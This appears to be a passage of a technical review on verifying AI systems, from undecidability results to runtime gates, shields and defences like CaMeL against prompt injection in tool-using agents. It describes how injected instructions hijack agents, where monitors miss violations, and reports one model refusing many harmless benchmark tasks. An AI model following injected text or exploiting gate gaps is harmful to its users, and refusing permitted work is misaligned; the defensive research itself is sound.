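| More than half the time | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% (the test rarely finishes) | 25% to 75% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | Less than 75% |

A calibration-safe $A$ therefore never outputs "halts" for this program. The program then halts with at least 99% probability, and people can prove this.

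In the last row, $A$'s only fault is that it gives the right answer too rarely. A system that outputs "halts" 40% of the time for a program that certainly halts, and otherwise abstains, is never wrong but does not meet the definition. If calibration ruled out only overconfidence, by requiring a halting probability of at least $p - 0.25$, $A$ could output "halts" 40% of the time for the new Gödel program. This would count as solving it, because the paper's definition of AGI requires only some chance of success. The impossibility result therefore depends on treating excessive caution as unsafe. The paper's conclusion that $A$ must always abstain is also slightly too strong, because its definition allows $A$ to output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

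### How much capability this costs

If $A$ is safe, the simple Gödel_program does the same thing as the program "return 0", which $A$ can easily certify. An owner who needs that behaviour can use the shorter program instead. Extending $A$ to handle its Gödel_program doesn't remove the limitation, because the extended system has a new Gödel_program, but nobody needs that one either.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result is about the worst case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs may often call a general-purpose AI system, so self-reference might not be rare. They seem right about the calls, but a call alone doesn't cause the problem. The program's behaviour has to depend on $A$'s verdict about that same program in a way that makes the verdict false. An update tool that installs whatever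 $A$ approves, for example, doesn't do this.

Besides the self-referential programs in the theorem, a real verifier would also abstain on many ordinary ones because they are long or badly written, and that loss is probably much larger. But self-reference arises naturally when an agent has to approve a successor that reasons as it does, and Löb's theorem creates a related obstacle there.

### Verifiers that only run tests

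In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Part of the argument concerns neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would show that P = NP. Agarwal notes that this is the relevant limit for today's language models, because Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to systems with fixed context windows and finite precision.

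The other part is less convincing. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and that two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. The example is a classifier that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if $x > \theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Classifiers with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input in that range must certify both or neither.

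But Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system's parameters, and this system has only one, $\theta$. A verifier that reads $\theta$ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast. The theorem holds only for verifiers that run the system without reading its parameters. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* has a similar theorem about verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approve the system whenever that behaviour is right. For any such verifier, some system behaves well on the observed inputs and badly on others. Both results limit what testing can establish, but neither rules out proofs about the program's text.

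Agarwal also ran an experiment with a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network had to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs, calculates the range of values each layer could produce, and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but not larger ones, and its lower bound for the whole square was 0.0002.

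Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theorem about finitely many inputs predicts. However, interval bound propagation doesn't sample inputs. Its bounds are loose because it treats the units in a layer as if they could all take their worst values at once, and dividing the square into smaller boxes would tighten the bounds. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of points, so it may break the requirement somewhere, in which case no sound verifier should certify it.

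Agarwal's practical advice still holds despite these objections. A certificate for a limited range of inputs should state that range, and ensuring that the range covers the inputs the system will receive in use is harder than the verification itself.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for a program may no longer apply after the program rewrites itself. In the June 2026 paper with the theorem about observed inputs, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. $\Phi$ is a program that always finishes, and if two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other.

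Let $P$ be a property of the function that a program computes. His theorem has three conditions:

- The program that never outputs anything violates $P$.
- The successor of that silent program also violates $P$.
- Some program satisfies $P$ but has a successor that violates it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor match on $P$, meaning that both satisfy it or both violate it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this matching property, which is non-trivial because the silent program has it and the program in the last condition does not.

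Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to satisfy $P$ will still satisfy it after the next modification. He also infers that a system can be permanently certified only once it has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is narrow rather than general.

A simple example shows that lasting certification doesn't require a system to stop changing. Let $P$ be "always answers and never outputs 7", and let each modification add 1 to every output. The silent program violates $P$ because it never answers, and so does its successor. A program that always outputs 6 satisfies $P$, but its successor always outputs 7. All three conditions therefore hold. Yet a program that starts by always outputting 8 will always output $8 + n$ after $n$ modifications, which is never 7. This one-line proof certifies every version of the program, even though it never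 stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem shows that no algorithm works for every program, but he treats it as if it showed that no particular changing system has a proof.

His inference about the next modification fails on the example he uses to show that the three conditions can hold together. In that example, $P$ is "answers on every input", and the modification makes a program give no answer on any input except 0. The modified program never satisfies $P$, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is correct for every system known to satisfy $P$. The theorem still holds here, but only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary current program satisfies $P$.

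In the add-one example, the question about the next modification really is undecidable. For any program T, one can write a program that outputs 6 on input $n$ if T stops after exactly $n$ steps, and 8 if it does not. This program always answers and never outputs 7, but its successor outputs 7 for some input exactly if T halts. People who build a self-modifying system therefore can't start from an arbitrary safe program and rely on a general method to approve its changes. They have to choose the first program $x_0$ and the modifications so that some set $I$ of programs satisfies

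$$x_0 \in I, \qquad \Phi(I) \subseteq I, \qquad \text{every program in } I \text{ satisfies } P$$

In the example, $I$ can be the set of programs that always answer with 8 or more. This is an invariant like the hallway robot's, but it applies to programs instead of positions.

The theorem's first condition also excludes pure safety properties such as "never send the strike command", which a program that does nothing satisfies. This gap is easy to close, because the proof needs only one program that agrees with its successor and one that doesn't. If $P$ is "never outputs 7", the silent program and its successor both satisfy it, while the program that always outputs 6 still has a successor that violates it. The undecidability result therefore extends to this safety property, and the program that starts at 8 is still a counterexample to the inference.

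A system with a fixed function is also not necessarily narrow. A household robot can run the same program for years while learning the layout of each new kitchen, because its policy depends on its whole history. By Gumbau Mezquita's definition, this robot has stopped changing, but it could still be general. It is difficult to verify for the reason Jilk raised, that the proof must cover everything the robot might learn.

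Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that a small, fixed set of permitted modifications may avoid the theorem, though the agent would lose some capacity for self-improvement. A program that counts upwards is not a model of an intelligent agent, and the example doesn't show how much an agent could improve while staying inside a set $I$ that people can find.

He also extends Yampolskiy's regress, arguing that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, and would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and one that only checks motor commands doesn't have to represent everything the agent could compute.

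### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; expanded version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025). Since no general method can check arbitrary programs, they propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This gives infinitely many possible systems, each of which can be proved to have the property from the way it was built. For example, one layer of a neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so a network of a hundred layers also finishes in finite time.

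Many other properties don't carry over so easily. Suppose no part of a household robot may move faster than 0.6 metres per second near a person. Its arm moves at up to 0.3 metres per second relative to the base, and the base at up to 0.5. Each meets the limit alone, but together they can move the hand at 0.8. Someone has to prove that each component and each way of combining components is safe. Melo and colleagues leave for future work the application to language models.

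They also describe a filter that avoids analysing the model. A judge function $J$ takes an input $i$ and an output $o$ and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. The filtered version of a model $M$ is

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1 \\ o^{+} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $o^{+}$ is a fallback that $J$ accepts for that input. Like Jilk's governor, this design needs no proof about the part that does the thinking. It does require that $M$ always finishes, since otherwise $J$ has nothing to judge. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining $J$, and that the fallback may make the system less accurate. If $J$ rejects every way of gripping a wet glass and the fallback is "stay still", the washing-up doesn't get done.

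For an agent, $J$ must also depend on what happened earlier. It may be fine to heat a pan of oil and fine to leave the kitchen, but not to heat the oil and then leave straight away. Melo and colleagues recognise that loops are a problem for agents, because an agent can run forever even if the language model inside it always finishes. Judging single outputs also doesn't cover the agent's whole run.

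### The cost of making everything finite

Their remedy is to make the whole agent stop after a finite number of steps, which they compare to mortality. They argue that alignment then becomes decidable, although they stress that this doesn't make the agent aligned. Decidability also requires limiting the inputs to a finite set, as they are for a network with $L$ input bits. Without that limit, the programs above that output 6 or 8 always halt, yet no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a 6 ever appears.

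Even then, exhaustive checking is rarely feasible. A single decision has $2^L$ possible inputs, but an agent that receives $L$ bits in each of $N$ cycles has $2^{LN}$ possible sequences of observations. Melo and colleagues suggest about $2^{80}$ as a tractable limit. Checking that many cases at a billion per second would take 38 million years, and 80 bits is only ten characters of ordinary text. They mention a method for neural networks that needs less computation, which enumerates regions of input space where the network is linear, rather than individual inputs.

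They propose two ways to force an agent to halt. One is a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. The other is a utility function

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that rises with operating time until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter guarantees halting if each step finishes and the agent cannot tamper with it. The utility function does so only if the agent really maximises it, and whether an agent pursues the objective its designers specified is the very question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

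In 2024, Melo and colleagues wrote that such a penalty "would effectively reduce its capabilities in the time-domain". A robot that has to stop for good after a day can cook dinner, but it can't look after a garden all summer. Its owner could restart it every morning, but if it keeps its memory, the restarts form another loop with no limit on the total running time. If it doesn't keep its memory, it has to learn the kitchen again each day. The robot also needs a safe way to stop, since it may be carrying boiling soup when its time runs out.

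Many safety proofs don't require this sacrifice. The motionless robot runs forever and provably never sends a strike command, and the hallway robot's invariant holds for as long as it keeps driving. Both proofs require each cycle to finish, but they don't require the robot ever to stop running. The same requirement is enough for the filter, provided that $J$ has access to the relevant history and some acceptable action is always available. Limiting the computing time per cycle reduces capability much less than that sacrifice does, and a robot that has to react in time needs such a limit anyway.

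Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite machines don't solve the problem either. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The theorem shows that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in all finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. The proof describes a computer's run as a grid of moments and memory cells, and constructs a sentence that some finite grid satisfies exactly if the run halts. Its negation is then true in all finite structures exactly if the run never halts. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can check any single finite machine, but no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. He thinks a self-modifying agent needs the wider guarantee because it may produce any of those configurations next.

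Trakhtenbrot's theorem, too, is about arbitrary statements, and some particular statements can be proved for every finite size. For example, the two-line robot stays still however much memory it has. Self-modification alone also doesn't require a guarantee for all hardware. A robot with fixed memory can rewrite its software any number of times, but its memory allows only finitely many states. Checking all those states covers every rewrite, unless the robot adds hardware or moves to another computer.

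Gumbau Mezquita's point about the computation required is harder to answer. Even for one fixed finite machine, checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method is fast in all such cases, and Melo and colleagues agree that a decidable question may still be intractable. Designers can avoid the worst cases by choosing systems and specifications with short proofs, but neither paper establishes how capable those systems can be.

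## Gates that block forbidden actions

A gate is a component between an agent and the outside world that inspects each proposed action and passes only permitted ones. Jilk's governor and the filter that Melo and colleagues describe are both gates, and other researchers call gates shields, monitors or gatekeepers. A gate has to check only the sequence of events that occurs, one action at a time, whereas checking every sequence that a capable agent might meet takes far too long. If the rule it enforces meets three conditions, a gate's checks are enough to prove that the agent never breaks the rule, however the agent works inside.

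### One proof for every agent

Let $G'$ be the set of permitted histories. After a permitted history $h$, the gate can safely send an action if the history will stay permitted whatever the agent observes next. Write $A(h)$ for the set of these actions:

$$A(h) = \{\, y \in Y : hyx \in G' \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}$$

The conditions are:

- The empty history is permitted, and $A(h)$ contains at least one action for every permitted history $h$.
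- A program can determine whether a proposed action is in $A(h)$, and can find a fallback action $f(h)$ that is in $A(h)$.
- The program finishes both tasks before the next observation is due.

If $G'$ is decidable and there are finitely many actions and observations, a program can do both tasks by trying every combination. This would be far too slow if the observations were camera images. Practical rules therefore tend to limit a quantity that a program can calculate directly, such as a stopping distance.

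In each cycle, the gate does the following:

```
given a permitted history h:
    wait for the agent's proposal y, but not past the deadline
    if y has arrived and is in A(h), send y
    otherwise, send f(h)
```

The proof that the history always stays permitted is by induction. The empty history is permitted. If the history is permitted at the start of a cycle, the gate sends either a proposal in $A(h)$ or the fallback, which is also in $A(h)$, so the history stays permitted whatever the sensors report next. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, which may be a neural network, learn from experience, choose at random or hang without proposing anything.

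The gate also does not change the behaviour of an agent that already obeys the rule. Such an agent proposes an action in $A(h)$, in time, after every history $h$ that it can reach without the gate. Until the gate first intervened, the agent would act exactly as it does without the gate, so it would only reach histories that it can also reach without the gate. After each of these, it proposes an action in $A(h)$ in time and the gate passes it, so there is never a first intervention.

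An action can fall outside $A(h)$ even if it would happen to cause no harm. If a robot proposes to reverse without looking, the gate blocks it even when nobody is behind the robot, because another possible observation would have shown a collision.

This is a theorem about output signals. It assumes that the gate reads an accurate history, that every motor command passes through the gate, and that the gate's program runs as written.

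### Why Rice's theorem still holds

Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine whether an arbitrary agent will obey a rule like this. The gate only checks whether one action, given the finite history before it, would break the rule, and blocks the action if it would.

A gate that forbids striking works even on the robot that runs a program T in memory and tries to strike if T halts. The robot will never strike, whether or not T halts.

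The gate will intervene in this robot's behaviour if and only if T halts, so no program can determine, for every agent, whether the gate will ever change what the agent does. The developers can prove in advance that any agent behind the gate will obey the rule, but they have no general way to predict how much useful work the gate will prevent.

### A robot that has to brake

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor of numbered cells and must never go past cell 9, because the next cell is a staircase. In each cycle, it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward by that number of cells. A robot that brakes from speed 3 moves 2 cells, then 1, then none. From speed $v$, it needs

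$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells to stop.

The obvious gate checks whether the robot's next position is at most 9. Suppose the robot is at cell 7 with speed 3. If it brakes, it moves to cell 9 with speed 2, which passes the check. But in the next cycle, even braking takes it to cell 10 and down the stairs. The set of histories in which the robot has stayed at or below cell 9 is decidable, but it fails the condition that some safe action must always be available.

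A better gate permits an action only if the resulting position $p$ and speed $v$ satisfy

$$p + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \le 9$$

The left side is the cell where the robot would stop if it braked from now on. Braking doesn't change this number, because the robot moves forward $v-1$ cells and its remaining stopping distance falls by $v-1$. If the condition holds now, it will still hold after braking, so the robot can always fall back on braking. At cell 4 with speed 2, for example, the robot may keep its speed, which takes it to cell 6, where it needs one more cell to stop. It may not accelerate, because it would reach cell 7 with speed 3 and need three more cells to stop.

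With perfect information, this stricter rule restricts the robot no more than necessary. Whenever the left side is more than 9, the robot will pass cell 9 even if it brakes in every cycle, so any gate that protects it from the stairs has to rule out the same states. The gate never changes the actions of a robot that would have stayed off the stairs without it.

This changes if the position sensor is inaccurate. The gate then has to use the farthest cell where the robot could be. Suppose that the sensor reports cell 6:

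| Largest possible sensor error | Farthest possible position | Cells left before the stairs | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Speed 1 is still allowed in the last row because the robot can lower it to 0 before moving again. The robot must now stop, even though it may be at cell 3 with six free cells ahead of it. Its motors and planner are the same in every row, and the proof works equally well, but uncertainty about its position reduces the robot's capability by forcing it to go slower.

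The gate should also store the limit it has calculated for the robot's position. Suppose the sensor's largest error is 1 and it reads cell 6 while the robot is moving at speed 2. The robot is at cell 7 at most, so after braking it is at cell 8 at most. If the next reading is 9, a gate that uses only that reading would calculate a limit of cell 10 and treat the rule as already broken. A gate that keeps the lower of the two limits would use cell 8. With this change, braking remains a valid fallback whatever the sensor reads, as long as its error never exceeds the stated maximum.

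### Rules that no gate can enforce

Computer security researchers worked out the general theory of such gates well before anyone applied it to language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a mechanism that watches a program run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. This is because the mechanism judges each run by itself and must decide based on what has happened so far.

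*Science of Security Historical Perspective* gives examples of rules that a monitor can and cannot enforce. A monitor can enforce "only Alice can read file F" and "don't send a message after reading file F". It cannot enforce "every request is serviced", because that is not a safety property. It also cannot enforce a rule that one value must not be correlated with another, or that the average running time must be three seconds, because those rules concern many runs taken together and the monitor observes only one.

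A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because the monitor has to be a program. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the earlier account on this point and compared monitoring with other methods. Analysing a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is decidable, but a monitor can enforce many such properties.

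Schneider's monitors stop a program when it is about to break a rule. That is a good fallback for software that sends messages, but a moving robot cannot simply stop acting. It is therefore much harder to ensure that a machine that moves has a safe action available at every step.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to language-model agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. Ray requires a gate to block every violation and never alter the behaviour of an agent that complies. Such a gate exists for a rule if and only if some behaviour satisfies the rule, the rule is a safety property, and a program can determine whether a finite history can continue without a violation. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking is always a safe fallback. That assumption fits an email assistant better than it fits the robot in the corridor.

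Ray gives "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of a rule that no gate can enforce. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed a moment later. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation, but not when the agent needs the payment to go through before it can confirm.

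People can often replace such a rule with a stricter one that has a deadline. Instead of requiring a household robot to turn off the hob eventually, its owner could require it to do so within 20 minutes, which is a safety property. As the deadline approaches, $A(h)$ shrinks until turning off the hob is the only action left, and the gate sends that command itself if the robot doesn't. The deadline also prevents anyone from making a stew that takes two hours.

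Ray also studies whether a program can determine if a written rule ever forbids anything, which is a basic check for mistakes. No program can do this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. If counters only go up and rules compare them only with constants, a program can always do it using a polynomial amount of memory. This more limited language can still express many everyday rules, such as a daily spending cap for each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

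### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. It may have to break a safety rule many times, for example by crashing, before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposes a gate that prevents violations both during and after training.

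The method calculates the permitted actions automatically. The designers supply a safety rule in a formal language and a simplified, finite model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. It removes every state in which a violation has occurred, then keeps removing states from which the environment can force the agent into a removed state, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are those from which the agent can always stay safe. In the corridor example, the algorithm would first remove all positions beyond cell 9, then cell 9 with speed 2, then cell 7 with speed 3, and eventually arrive at the braking rule without anyone working out the formula.

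The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. In both cases, the learner is free to find the most rewarding policy that the shield allows. The guarantee depends on how accurate the simplified model is, and a finite model of a whole kitchen is much harder to write than one of a corridor. As Ray points out, shields of this kind also depend on a program being able to check exactly whether a state is safe.

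Cameras rarely provide such certainty. A neural network may report that there is a 90% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a gate that demands certainty would then hardly ever let the robot move. Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang, Marra and colleagues introduced in 2023, use the probabilities directly. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The shield multiplies it by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

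$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(\text{safe} \mid s, b)\;\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Logical rules written by people connect what the sensors report to the probability of safety, for instance "driving forward into an obstacle is unsafe".

Suppose that the agent would drive forward 80% of the time and brake 20% of the time. With a 90% chance of an obstacle, driving forward is safe with probability 0.1, and braking is always safe. The shield raises the overall chance of a safe action from 28% to 74%, but the agent still drives towards the probable obstacle with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.2)$, or about 29%. If each action's probability of being safe is either 0 or 1, the formula blocks unsafe actions completely, like an ordinary gate. Otherwise, it lets the agent keep moving but doesn't guarantee safety, and its benefit depends on whether the network's probabilities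 are accurate.

### Language models that use tools

For an agent that works through software, the gate can inspect calls to tools, such as "send this email" or "transfer this sum". The arguments of a call are exact symbols, so the gate avoids the errors that come from interpreting camera images. The main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

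CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the request. Another model reads untrusted text and extracts values, such as a date or an address, but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before each tool call. Text in an email may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a tool call that the program doesn't contain.

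The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it has seen the data. If an agent trying to move a dinner booking learns that the restaurant has closed, it can look for another one only if its program already provided for that possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, each of which uses CaMeL. They used two sets of tasks. One has 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment. The other divides 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, among several agents.

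| Model | Equipment tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

On the AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. An extended version that also protects messages between agents reduced it to zero. The protection cut the number of AgentDojo tasks GPT-4.1 completed by about half, but cut GPT-5.5's by less than a sixth, perhaps because a model that is better at programming can write code that covers more of what might happen. However, Fable 5's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points on the equipment tasks. Its AgentDojo scores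 were low partly because it refused many of the harmless tasks. On the 45 that it never refused, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

These figures are for CaMeL without its policies on individual tool calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran a single CaMeL agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies off and on. Turning the policies on reduced task completion from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, the agent resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

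Results also depend heavily on how the gate is implemented. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a gate that lets the model choose each tool call after seeing the previous result. In the paper's tests, an agent with this gate completed 59 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 29 for a version of CaMeL adapted to the same test. CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks, the lowest rate in the comparison.

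CaMeL has no proof that its tracking of data is correct, but Garby and colleagues wrote one for a system of this type. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". They proved in Lean that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the same interpreter that runs the agent.

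This seems to conflict with Schneider's limit, since "x has no influence on y" is a rule about many runs. The interpreter instead enforces a stricter rule that it can check in a single run, namely that the labels must follow the data everywhere. Any program that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the original one, but the interpreter will also stop some harmless programs.

To recover some of the lost capability, the language has an explicit command for treating untrusted data as trusted. An agent needs this command if, for example, the user asks it to pay a bill from a file. With the command, Garby and colleagues' agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Without it, the agent completed fewer tasks, but the theorem about untrusted data holds without exceptions.

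### Checking each call or the whole plan

Other systems don't change how the model works and rely on the gate for all protection. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a signed permit for every tool call. In its banking example, the gate issues a permit to send money only if the agent has checked the balance and given an allowed reason, and the recipient's name or account comes from a trusted source. The permit lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

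With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, the gate reduced successful attacks from 33.23% to zero, while completion of harmless tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the remaining successes to the scope of the gate and its policy, not to failures of enforcement. Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the gate could easily decide before the next observation, as required. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks before running the tests. This was fair, but a general assistant would face tasks that no policy author had read about.

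Even if a proof checker must approve every action, unsafe actions can get through when the policy is incomplete. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a gate that uses Lean to check that each file operation meets its stated preconditions. The gate blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar operations. Lean checked the preconditions correctly, but they didn't cover the other 33% of unsafe actions, so the gate let those through.

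A gate that sees one call at a time also cannot enforce rules about what must eventually happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can check such rules because CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. It turns the program into a finite diagram of possible steps, and a model checker (a program that explores all paths through such a diagram) tests it against the rules before any tool runs. One rule for a computer security team is that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A gate that checks single calls cannot catch a forgotten ticket, because there is no call to block, but the model checker can find a path on which the program ends with the ticket still open. It then sends this path back to the language model, which can repair its plan.

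Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe variants of a plan for handling a security alert, and their system caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL's policies caught one. They had expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL cannot express. Their system verifies a particular program, so Ray's result about payments and confirmations doesn't apply. This works because CaMeL's planner writes in a restricted form of Python. The guarantee covers only the plan. It ensures that the agent will ask to close the ticket if the plan runs to the end, but the ticket might not close if the ticketing system is down.

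Nikolaou and colleagues also compared CaMeLoT and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems allowed a successful plan in 42 cases and blocked the plan in 17. CaMeLoT alone allowed a successful plan in 9 cases, and CaMeL alone in 7. In the other 22, both allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. Most of the disagreements came from facts that are unknown before the program runs, such as who can read a file, so they keep CaMeL's checks in place during the run.

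### Uncertain results from tools

Software agents can also receive inaccurate data, as in the example of the position sensor. A tool may return a slightly outdated number or a record with the wrong source attached. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proposes a gate that allows an action only if it would be acceptable for every result that the record might plausibly represent.

In their example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. The available record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, for which the highest acceptable score is 0.60. But the score could have come from a sanctions screen instead, for which the limit is 0.52, and the current score could differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

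| What might be wrong | Highest plausible score | Limit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| The score and the source | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

A gate that checked the two kinds of error separately would approve the transaction. CAGE lists the possible sources and calculates the worst score for each. In Delattre and colleagues' tests, there were between 8 and 18 possible sources for a single labelling error. CAGE refuses this transaction and passes the decision to a person, as it does for any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. Above 0.50, at least one of the separate checks would already fail.

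Delattre and colleagues prove that every gate with this guarantee must be conservative near the boundary, whatever method it uses. It has to refuse an action if it can't rule out a plausible version of the record that would make the action unacceptable. The agent could approve credit-check scores up to 0.60 by itself if the records were perfectly reliable, but these errors lower that limit to 0.42. This restriction is comparable to the corridor robot's loss of speed.

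If the company has written its policy as a program, CAGE can certify the decision against the policy itself. Otherwise, CAGE certifies a trained model that imitates the policy, and the certificate applies only to that model. The error limits are estimates. Delattre and colleagues set the limit on numerical drift at the 95th percentile of the errors they measured after deliberately introducing faults, so some errors in their own tests were larger.

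### When the judge makes mistakes

Some rules depend on a judgement that no exact program can make. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the recipient against the list is easy, but recognising personal information usually takes a language model, which makes mistakes of unpredictable size.

Such a judge gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more violations. For a given probability $\beta$ of missing a violation, a gate using only this score has a lowest possible probability $B(\beta)$ of blocking a harmless action. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best gate blocks an action when its score is sufficiently more likely for a violation than for a harmless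 action, with some randomness at the borderline. Improving on $B(\beta)$ requires new information, such as whether the user or a web page asked for the email.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a fraction $q$ of the proposed actions are violations and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one missed violation in $H$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

If a gate misses 5% of violations ($\beta = 5\%$) and an average of 1% of the agent's steps are violations, the probability that at least one violation gets through in 100 steps is about 4.9%. If every step is a violation because the agent is trying to do harm, the probability is more than 99%.

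Conformal calibration can certify such a gate. The developers collect examples of violations, run the judge on them, and choose a threshold that lets few enough through. If later violations resemble the examples statistically, the expected rate of missed violations stays below a chosen limit $\delta$. This holds even if the judge is poor, because when no other threshold meets the limit, the calibration sets the gate to block every action, which misses no violations.

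In Ray's tests, 23 judges scored the instructions for AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and 35 attacks. With a limit of 5%, the calibration set every judge to block everything. The small number of attacks is enough to explain this. The standard method adds one imaginary miss to the results, so with $n$ examples of violations it cannot certify a rate below $1/(n+1)$. Ray used half of the 35 attacks for calibration at a time, and even 18 examples give a minimum of 5.3%, which is above the limit. Even a perfect judge would therefore have been set to block everything.

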